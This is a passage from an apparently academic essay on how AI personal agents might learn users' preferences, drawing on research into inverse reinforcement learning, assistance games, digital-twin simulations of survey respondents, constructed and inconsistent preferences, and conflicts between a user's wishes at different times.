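The same choices can fit opposite preferences. Suppose a user must choose between a nonstop flight that arrives before a dinner and a layover that arrives after it, and buys the nonstop. The obvious explanation is that the user wants to be at the dinner. The nonstop then scores 1 and the layover 0, and the user picks the higher score. But the choice also fits a user who wants to miss the dinner and reliably chooses badly. The nonstop then scores −1 and the layover 0, and the user picks the lower score. An agent that accepted the first explanation would book the nonstop next time, while an agent that accepted the second would book the layover to correct the user's mistake. Watching more bookings wouldn't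 help, because the second explanation reverses both the scores and how the user chooses, so it always predicts the same booking as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one, even though most people would call it absurd. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer can turn the sensible explanation into the absurd one by adding only two minus signs, so the programs have almost the same length.

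Some silly explanations may even be shorter than the true one. For example, the user might want nothing and act out the policy $\pi$ by reflex. Unlike this reflex account, the true account has to say which mistakes the user makes and how large they are, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what they will pay for wine by less. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reflex account is among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the true account is more complicated, and support this with informal arguments.

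Their poker example shows the same problem in a more ordinary case. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Neither explanation makes her perverse. A friend could find out which is true by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

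Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like the friend's "normative assumptions". They concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no amount of observation can supply them. People understand one another because they share many of these assumptions. Language models have probably absorbed many too, since they learn from text in which people constantly explain each other's behaviour. Hardly any agent will conclude that its user is trying to miss dinner and failing. The remaining disputes are over smaller questions, such as whether a user who pays $100 extra to avoid changing planes is showing a preference to respect or an anxiety they would rather be rid of. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and that one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

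When users only want to save effort on an errand, the agent can book whatever they would have booked, so it only needs to predict their choices accurately. Prediction is not enough when the agent is supposed to choose better than the user would have. Someone who has missed the last four family dinners by booking too late does not want an agent that also books late. The agent has to treat the late bookings as mistakes, which it can't infer from the bookings alone.

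Asking the user is the natural solution, and usually a good one. But answering a question is also behaviour, and a person who reliably did the opposite of what they wanted would presumably also say the opposite. The agent therefore has to assume that people mean roughly what they say. That assumption is much safer than most, though Ellis and Huang's prompts suggest that what people say can differ considerably from what they mean.

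### Assistance games

The classic reply is to stop asking the agent to settle on a goal and then pursue it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a two-player game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, only the human knows the reward function, but the robot's payoff is the human's reward. Since the robot starts out uncertain about what the human wants, it has a reason to watch and learn before committing to a goal.

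The human also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that what would be best for the human to do if the robot weren't there may not be the best way to play the game. Suppose a user will book one trip while the agent watches, and the agent will then book ten more. The user would pay $55 to avoid changing planes, but the agent assigns equal probability to $55 and $10. Today the nonstop costs $60 more than the connection, so a user thinking only of today should take the connection. A user who would pay only $10 would do the same, so the agent can't learn from this choice which figure is right.

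On the ten later trips, the nonstop costs only $40 more. Booking it would leave the first kind of user $15 better off per trip and the second kind $30 worse off. An agent that still thinks both kinds are equally likely will book the connection every time, and a user of the first kind will miss out on $150 of value. If that user takes the nonstop today, they lose $5 but show the agent which kind of user they are. An agent that expects users to teach it through their choices will draw the right conclusion, because someone who would pay only $10 to avoid changing planes would never have paid the extra $60.

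The method can treat instructions similarly. In later work on "inverse reward design", which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a system treat its designer's stated goal as evidence about the true goal, given the situation the designer had in mind. For a personal agent, "the cheapest flight to Chicago" would be a good guide among flights that land at similar times, but the agent should become less sure of what the user wants once it finds that the cheapest one would make the user miss dinner.

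All this depends on the agent correctly understanding how its user behaves. In the original game, the human acts rationally. But a real user might take the connection today out of habit, without meaning to teach the agent anything. An agent that expects a lesson will conclude that the user hardly minds changing planes, and will book ten connections with complete confidence. An agent that expected no teaching would have stayed unsure and might have asked.

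*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Its method also solves the game much faster, which made it possible to try larger problems, and in the solutions the human did teach and the robot learned from it. But the designer still needs some account of how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the agent cannot get that account just from watching them. If the agent starts with a wrong account and holds to it firmly, further observations may only make it more certain of the wrong goal.

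Malik and colleagues' faster method also relies on the human having full information, including about their own reward function. The user must therefore already know whether avoiding a connection is worth $55 or $10 to them, even if they have never told anyone. Many travellers have no such figure in mind until they see the fares, so before then they have nothing definite to teach the agent.

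## Whether a model captures the person or the average person

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, most of the agents' success came from knowing how people in general choose. That knowledge is enough when the user wants what most people want, but it fails when the user is unusual, which is when a personal agent is supposed to be most useful.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose a survey asks travellers how much they mind changing planes, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The average answer is 60, and one user answers 85, a deviation of 25 points. Part of this deviation is stable, meaning that it would appear again if the survey repeated the question next month. The rest is noise, perhaps because the user had just spent a night in an airport. If the user's answers would average 78 over many repetitions, 18 points are stable and 7 are noise.

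The stable points don't all concern changing planes, because some people give high answers to nearly everything. If this user's answers run 3 points above average across all questions, the other 15 points are a particular taste:

$$85 = 60 + 3 + 15 + 7$$

An agent needs those 15 points to book flights for this user rather than for an average traveller, but it can score well without them. Suppose five users answer 85, 65, 60, 50 and 40. An agent that guesses 60 for everybody misses by 12 points on average. Researchers often report accuracy as 100 minus the average miss, so this agent scores 88% without telling any of the users apart. A second agent that guesses 12 points too low for each user also scores 88%, yet it ranks all five correctly. The correlation between guesses and answers across users distinguishes the two agents. The second agent's correlation is 1, while the first agent has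 none because its guess never varies.

### The 85% result

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first encouraging results. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, families, work and opinions. The researchers then put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

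These agents answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and picked the same option as their person 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. The agents therefore matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own (69% divided by 81%).

People's own consistency is a sensible yardstick, since an agent can hardly predict an answer that the person will change within two weeks. But the 85% should be compared with the 71% that agents reached on the same scale when they received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. The interview added 14 points to that baseline. Agents kept most of this gain when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, still scoring 79%. The participants also played five games in which they decided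 how much real money to keep, share or contribute. The interviews did not significantly reduce the agents' errors in predicting those decisions.

### Five distortions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested similar agents on less familiar questions. Each agent, which they call a digital twin, was a language model that answered as a real person after receiving that person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, using methods registered in advance. Each twin took the same studies as its human. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

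The twins were 74.8% accurate. Random guesses scored 62.9%, and the same model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, so the 500 answers added 1.4 points. Twins that had only demographic facts scored 74.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the full version. The average correlation across people was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. It helps somewhat in guessing which of two users minds layovers more, but very little in guessing how much either of them minds.

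Peng and colleagues also described five ways in which the twins misrepresented their humans. One was that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model with no profile than to those of their own humans. Another was stereotyping, as shown by the twins' answers being closer still to those of the demographic twins.

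Stereotyping can be much worse when a model knows only a person's demographics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that Americans' politics explains only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, while models answered as if it explained up to 67%. Larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. An agent that learns its user's politics from their inbox could therefore draw many false conclusions about them.

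The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Their answers showed ideological leanings that their humans did not share, such as more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. The leaning on advertising would matter in an agent that decides what a shop may learn about its user. Agents built on the same model would probably share these leanings, which is the kind of bias that worried Hadfield and Koh.

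The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins had facts that their humans lacked, and they reasoned more carefully. Zhang and Ma (2026) found similar results with several open models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an irrelevant number, which pulls their estimates towards it. Twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Another task uses a vaccine scenario to test people's reluctance to cause harm by acting, even when doing nothing is riskier. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but twins built on five of the models refused it at most 9.4% of the time. The pattern may be weakening, since twins built on DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, compared with 5 to 7 for the other models.

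Hyper-rationality is a fault in some tasks but not others. Few users would want an agent to pay more for a sofa because it saw a high price first. Refusing the vaccine, however, can reflect a sincere belief that causing a harm is worse than allowing one. If a user holds that belief, an agent that treats it as a reasoning error overrides one of the user's values.

### How consistently people answer

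A low correlation could mean that the twins missed something stable about people, or that people answer partly at random and there was little stable to predict. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking the same people the same questions twice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) did this as part of a study of four public datasets, one of them from the Funhouse Mirrors project.

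They began with a simpler test, comparing each dataset's language model with a predictor that gives everyone the average of other people's answers to the question. The average was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one dataset, the model was 89.0% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, a figure comparable to the 85% result, but the average answer was 92.6% as accurate.

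The same dataset contained repeated answers from 2,057 people to 49 questions, usually about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question and estimated how much of the variance in the remaining deviations was stable. The answer was 61.2%, which they split into the same parts as the made-up answer about changing planes:

| Part of the deviation | Made-up example | Share of variance | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
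|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 3 points | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Particular taste | 15 points | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 7 points | 38.8% | – | – |

People are therefore much more consistent than the model's errors suggest. A perfect predictor could have explained 61.2% of the variance in these deviations, but the model explained only 5.3%. Most of the variance it missed was predictable, so an agent's wrong guesses don't necessarily mean that its user is fickle.

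People are less consistent about some things than others. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.44 between the choices people made in the money games two weeks apart. By the same reckoning, less than half of the variation in those choices was stable. Memory may also inflate the consistency figures, since someone who remembers their earlier answer can repeat it without holding a settled view.

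### Why fuller profiles help so little

Particular tastes account for most of what is stable in people's answers, and a general profile is poorly suited to finding those tastes. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz but dislikes cilantro more than most people do, and a personality test would reveal neither.

A profile helps when it contains information related to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, the model recovered roughly a quarter of people's particular tastes, perhaps because the profile recorded their politics. On 29 questions about other matters, it recovered about 1%, although people's tastes on those questions were nearly as stable. Zhang and Ma also found that relevance mattered more than quantity. When twins predicted personality, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as the person's whole record.

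In the Funhouse Mirrors data, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in the deviations with no profile, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. This small gain came from information about the individual, because it vanished when Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among people. Using other models, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, did not help.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on people's actual answers, made the model worse at capturing particular tastes. In these data, the spread of the model's answers grew from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the simulated people looked almost as varied as real ones. But the variance it recovered from particular tastes fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, and in the dataset with repeated answers it fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. This is like a travel agent who learns that some customers hate changing planes, then books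 expensive nonstop flights for the wrong ones.

Part of the problem is how the model uses the information. From the same records, a standard statistical method called ridge regression explained 15.4% of the variance, while the language model explained 5.3%. The regression had an advantage, because it also learned from other people's answers to the same question. But a company with millions of users would have such data for common choices, and could use it to estimate what a user with a given history is likely to want. It would have much less data for unusual requests. Even the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variance, so much of the rest was probably missing from the records or present in a form that neither method could use.

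This is a serious problem for Krier's proposal that agents bargain on everyone's behalf. Nearly all his examples are particular tastes, such as when loud music is tolerable. Agents that filled the gaps with the average person's preferences would be bargaining with information a city council could get from a survey.

### Newer models and closer data

Most of these scores come from models that are old by late-2026 standards, and one of the four datasets relied on GPT-3. The revision by Park and colleagues uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Using only the interviews, Claude matched 69.4% of people's answers, barely more than the original 68.9%, but the test was somewhat harder because the researchers had removed 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview.

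Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised the figure to 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for the people themselves when they answered again two weeks later. These simulations also agreed with their own person more often (73% of the time) than with a simulation that had no profile (64%), which reverses the first of the five distortions. So a language model can do much more than reproduce the average person, at least on attitudes. Closely related data seem to have mattered a great deal, since decision trees, an older statistical method, scored 72.6% using the survey answers after training on other people's responses.

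The money games went much less well. None of the Claude simulations predicted people's choices more closely than the average choice did. When Park and colleagues checked whether the simulations could tell who would give or contribute more, the correlation averaged 0.11 for those with both interviews and surveys. They suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This is discouraging for personal agents, whose work looks more like the games than like an attitude survey. (Three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations, which makes the poor result easier to believe.)

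A deployed agent has one large advantage over the models in these studies, because it can watch its user make similar choices again and again. A single earlier answer recovered 58% of a person's particular taste, falling short of 100% because that answer contained noise too. Averaging several would remove more of the noise. If the noise is independent each time, the share that $n$ earlier answers recover should be roughly

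$$\frac{54.8}{54.8+37.5/n}$$

where 37.5 is the noise in percentage points, apart from a small shift in the person's general level. One answer gives 59%, close to the measured figure, and five give 88%. A user who had taken the same kind of trip five times might therefore have an agent that knew this particular taste very well.

Real choices repeat less exactly than survey questions. When a user books a trip, for example, the fares may have changed, or the user may be travelling with a baby for the first time. Knowledge of a user's preferences in one domain also may not carry over to another, as Shimizu and colleagues found with clothes and hotels. An agent will therefore probably know some of its user's preferences much better than others. It might know which groceries they buy each week, but its idea of what they would want for a funeral might be close to what the average person would want.

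The agent may at least be able to tell when it is predicting the user's own choice and when it is predicting the average person's. When Park and colleagues had Claude attach probabilities to its survey predictions, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. An agent that could do the same with purchases could ask its user whenever it had little information beyond the average. Asking works only if the user has an answer, and some of the 38.8% that counts as noise may come from people who had no answer before they took the survey.

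## Preferences that are formed in the act of choosing

Most designs for personal agents assume that the user already has a ranking of the options and that the agent only has to find it. The ranking is supposed to be complete, covering every pair of options, and consistent, so that a single utility function fits all the user's choices. It is also supposed to stay the same however the options are presented. For example, the user should rank three flights the same way regardless of the order they appear in or whether the agent asks "which one?" or "how much would you pay?"

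Economists and psychologists have collected evidence against all three parts of this assumption for about seventy years. Much of it suggests that people often form a preference only while choosing, and that the wording and order of the options affect what they end up preferring. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. An agent cannot look up such a preference beforehand, and it affects what the user will want when it decides what to show them.

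### Two choices that no utility function fits

Allais described the best-known inconsistency. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) illustrates it with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People choose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both chances are cut to a quarter, they choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000.

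Each choice seems sensible. A guaranteed $3,000 is hard to give up, whereas someone who will probably win nothing either way may as well try for the bigger prize. The trouble comes when an agent looks for one utility function behind both choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, which only fixes where the scale starts. Under expected utility, choosing the sure $3,000 means that

$$u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$$

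and choosing the 20% chance of $4,000 means that

$$0.2\,u(4000)>0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying both sides of the second line by 4 gives

$$0.8\,u(4000)>u(3000)$$

which contradicts the first line. Making the user more cautious or more daring doesn't help, because the contradiction holds whatever numbers the two prizes get.

The two pairs of options can describe the same situation at different times. Suppose a user has a 25% chance of winning a draw, and the prize is a choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, these options amount to a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, so the user may tell the agent to choose the chance of $4,000. After winning the draw, the same user may want the sure $3,000. An agent that asked before the draw would then do the opposite of one that asked afterward, though both would be following the user's wishes.

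Whether people show this inconsistency also depends on how the gambles are presented. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. The effect was more likely when the prizes were large and imaginary, and less likely when the experimenters described the gambles in stages, as in the draw above.

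Carelessness may also explain some of the Allais pattern. Cutting the chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so a random slip can more easily change the choice. Someone who makes few mistakes with the sure $3,000 might make many with the smaller chances, and the results would look like the Allais pattern. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by having 900 people put a value on gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of the Allais kind.

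Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have biases of their own. They prefer a stricter test on choices, which counts the effect only if the majority switches sides. In the usual models of noise, random errors can shrink a majority but not reverse it. By this test, 41% of the same 143 designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. But in McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, the effect and its reverse each appear in only 10% of cases, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid agree that earlier experimenters mostly tested numbers that tend to produce the effect. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that every user is inconsistent in this way, or that all the inconsistency is noise.

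In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) found in seven studies with 2,391 people that repeating a choice weakens the common-ratio effect but does not remove it. An agent that makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times might therefore still face the problem, even though good and bad luck average out over a long run. A designer also cannot simply replace expected utility with a better formula. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report that no prominent alternative explains the patterns they observed, and they propose a new one.

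### Asking for a price and asking for a choice

Changing the form of a question can reverse a preference. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

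Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare. On average, the students rated the strength of their preferences about 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), so they didn't see the choices as ties. Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students individually, with real winnings, three rounds of answers and reminders of their earlier answers. These students still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

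Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down, usually not far enough. People who choose have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds.

An agent that took all these answers at face value could lose its user money. After the experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet three times but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safe bet. He told Lichtenstein he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Suppose his agent buys the long shot for 550 points because he values it at that. It then swaps the long shot for the safe bet, because he prefers the safe bet, and sells that for 400. He is 150 points poorer and has no bet, although the agent followed one of his stated preferences at each step.

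The price a person is willing to pay may have an arbitrary origin, even if it is consistent with what they would pay for other things. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. On average, students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay up to $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay up to $16. Each fifth contained only about eleven students, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the digits affected what students would pay for all six products.

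The students' rankings were much more stable. More than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, that almost anything can influence their first decision within that range, and that they then keep later decisions consistent with the first. For example, someone who agrees to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will pay at least $25 for a better one.

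Preferences formed in the act of choosing are a problem for an agent that learns from its user's purchases, because the agent's first suggestion can help create the preference it records. Suppose a user would pay somewhere between $10 and $60 to avoid changing planes, and the first nonstop the agent shows costs $50 extra. The user takes it, and later takes others at $45 and $40. These choices are consistent, so the agent infers that the user values a nonstop at $50 or more. If the first nonstop had cost $15 extra, the user might have come to see $50 as absurd, and the agent would have recorded a different preference from equally consistent choices.

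### When neither option is better

A range of acceptable prices is one kind of gap in a ranking, but philosophers have mostly discussed larger gaps. Suppose a user has job offers from a law firm and an orchestra and, after careful thought, prefers neither. The offers need not be tied, just as $100 and the family dinner were not. If they were tied, an extra $1,000 a year from the law firm would settle the choice, because the better-paid law job is better than the original one and so must be better than anything equally good. Many people would still be torn after the raise, which means their ranking is incomplete.

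Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), use this small-improvement argument but draw different conclusions. Raz holds that such options are incomparable and that reason permits the person to choose either. Chang thinks they are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equal. On either view, an agent that gives each job a single number will invent a preference, since any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

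One objection is that the user may have a ranking without knowing what it is. Similarly, one of two suitcases may well be heavier even if someone can't tell which, and still can't after dropping a coin into one of them. An agent could help the user discover their ranking, for example by arranging for them to sit in on a rehearsal and spend a day at the firm. If the user is still torn after learning everything useful, more research will only delay the decision. An agent can't easily tell in advance whether more information will help, so it makes sense to look for some first and stop when new facts no longer change the user's mind.

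The agent can pick either hotel, because the user delegated the booking to avoid thinking about it, but it should give the choice of job back to the user. Chang has argued in later work that people can give themselves a reason for one option by committing to it. If so, the user can make the orchestra the better choice by committing to it, and an agent accepting the offer by email cannot do this for them.

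Small choices are also risky if the agent treats "no preference" as a tie. Suppose it trades a law offer at $91,000 for the orchestra job, then trades that for the same law job at $90,000. The user had no preference between the options in either trade, so both looked acceptable, but the user ends up with the same job for $1,000 less. As a simple safeguard, the agent can remember what it has given up and refuse anything the user would rank below it.

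### Preferences the user has yet to form

Sometimes a user has no preference because they don't know enough, and an agent can help them form one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the sole's tread, can't say how much of it they want until the agent explains what it does.

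Saracay and colleagues divide a product's features into three types. People can immediately state a preference about "search" features, such as price. They need to see examples before they can state one about "experience" features, and they need an explanation for "credence" features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. In a small study, 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater and could ask for examples or an explanation if they were unsure. All of them asked for help at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. People differed in which features they needed help with.

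The researchers then built a test called CoShop, in which AI agents shop for simulated users. Each user has a target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly, but starts out aware of only a few of the preferences that point to it. An agent has up to five turns of conversation to ask questions, show examples and explain features. It then searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of clothes, films or books and recommends five items, and the user picks one. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the target.

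None of the five models got above 56% in any of the three categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help the user form them. The models asked many questions and showed examples but rarely explained anything. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what the user had already said, and ended 37% of its conversations after two turns.

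When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving models the user's past ratings did not help. These models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are probably out of date. The scoring is also strict, since a real shopper might have been just as happy with another sweater.

A second benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), includes preferences that appear only when the agent mentions something relevant, such as a flight that comes with a free checked bag. In its shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met about 80% of the preferences users already had but hadn't mentioned, and about 23% of those triggered by such a mention. In the travel tasks, the figures were 88% and 65%. The model met every preference in fewer than 30% of shopping tasks and about a fifth of travel tasks. Telling models to think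 about what they didn't know about the user did not consistently improve results.

Both benchmarks make the problem easier in one way. In CoShop, the target is fixed from the start, and a preference never changes once the user becomes aware of it. Unlike Ariely and colleagues' students, a user who sees a $300 sweater first will want exactly the same sweater as one who sees a $30 sweater first. The simulated users discover preferences that the researchers had already written down, although Saracay and colleagues describe them as constructing preferences. The agent can teach users about sweaters, but it cannot change which one is right for them.

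### Whether experience settles the matter

Many real purchases may still be better described as discovering a preference than as forming one. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, real incentives and feedback to uncover them. Their early choices look erratic because they are still learning. On this view, the experiments mostly test people in unfamiliar situations, and an agent should give more weight to what its user does after trying something a few times.

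Ariely and colleagues tested whether experience removes the effect of an arbitrary number on the price people ask for. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, so everyone knew what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, participants named the payment they would need to listen to more of the noise, and heard it whenever they accepted a price. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, those who had started with 50 cents asked for 60, and the gap did not shrink with experience.

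This counts against a strong version of Plott's view, but hardly anyone buys and sells unpleasant noises, while people who shop for groceries every week have years of practice. People also answered fairly consistently when Ahn and colleagues surveyed them twice. Plott is probably right about many routine purchases and wrong about many rare ones. Delegation adds to the problem, because a user whose agent books every flight loses the practice that would have taught them what they like, and a user who has never booked a trip may never get that practice.

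### Correcting a user's choices

An agent could also try to separate its user's mistakes from their preferences. Economists developed this idea to help governments judge policies. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposed setting aside choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. One option then counts as better than another only if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the second when both are available. If a user booked a layover because a website showed the arrival time in the wrong time zone, an agent could ignore that booking. If the user's remaining choices conflict, this method doesn't rank the options.

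Identifying which choices are mistakes is the hard part. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people. The first tests whether people understood the options. The second uses their stated confidence in their choice. The third uses similar tasks that involve no risk and have a right answer. If people make the same odd choices in those tasks, this method counts the original choices as errors too.

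The methods gave conflicting results on whether the Allais pattern is a mistake. Checking people's understanding gave no reason to call it one. The comparison with risk-free tasks suggested that it was, while the confidence ratings suggested that the people who did not show the pattern were making the mistake. An agent would therefore correct opposite groups of users depending on whether it relied on the comparison or the confidence ratings.

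Bernheim and colleagues trust neither method. People often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen poorly. In the risk-free tasks, many people wrongly believed there was still a risk, and the pattern mostly disappeared among those who understood the task. Checking for misunderstandings worked better but missed many errors in tasks where the right answer was known. An agent that used only this check would leave some mistakes uncorrected, which seems better than overruling choices its user meant to make.

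Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a deeper objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that attempts to correct choices treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose consistent preferences should appear once the errors are removed. But psychology gives little reason to think that this inner agent exists. Suppose someone in a cafeteria chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, they might still feel more like cake when they see the cake first. They have made no error in reasoning, so correcting errors would not reveal what they "really" want.

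Bernheim and colleagues' approach is partly protected from this because it corrects false beliefs without judging goals. They question what evidence could show that someone who understood a decision, and chose well by their own standards, should have wanted something else. Their framework also allows for people who reject expected utility, so it could accept the Allais choices. But it still assumes that what a person wants depends only on the possible outcomes and their chances. The cafeteria customer's wants also depend on how the counter is arranged, so correcting every false belief would still leave two answers about what the customer wants.

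Krier raises this problem for his own proposal and doesn't resolve it. People often demand far more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Krier asks whether agents should "debias" their users' bargaining or represent their "psychological quirks". Suppose a resident would pay $20 a month for quiet evenings if her neighbour had the right to make noise, but would want $60 a month to give them up if she had the right to quiet. Her neighbour would pay up to $40 a month to play the drums. If she has the right to quiet and her agent uses the $60 figure, there is no deal. If the agent decides that the $60 reflects a bias and uses $20 instead, the neighbour plays the drums and pays her perhaps $30 a month.

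To remove the bias, the agent has to know which figure is biased. Part of the gap may not be bias, since someone who owns a right is richer than someone who has to buy it. The agent could check whether she misunderstands something, such as thinking the neighbour plans to play at midnight when he means to stop at eight. Once told, she might lower the $60 herself. If she knows the facts and still wants $60, an agent that bargains as if she wanted $20 is representing a more consistent person than the one who hired it. This may happen even if nobody decided that it should, since the digital twins Peng and colleagues tested reasoned more carefully than the people they were modelled on.

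The agent could instead show her both figures and ask which to use. She might say $60, because she is used to the quiet and would miss it, or she might find the gap silly and settle on $35. She would still be constructing that preference on the spot, but she would know both figures when she did.

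## Which wishes count when the user changes

Suppose a user tells their agent on Sunday not to order dessert all week, then on Wednesday night asks it for a cheesecake. Both wishes were definite when the user expressed them, unlike a preference that forms during a single choice. On Sunday, the user could probably have predicted Wednesday's request. An agent that works for the same person for months has to decide which instruction counts.

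### Taking sides

Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) gives an economist's account of this kind of conflict, which arises when someone knows how they will choose later and would choose differently if they could settle the matter now. Ordinary changes of mood don't qualify. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight books a hotel room with a television, but one who would rather not watch it, despite expecting to want to, asks for a room without one. Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

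An agent can serve the first traveller by planning ahead. Serving the second is harder because the traveller wants the agent to block what they will want tonight. Schelling says that such people act as if two selves took turns in command, with no higher authority to weigh one against the other. He therefore doesn't expect their choices on these matters to be transitive or stable over time, as they would have to be for a single utility function to represent them.

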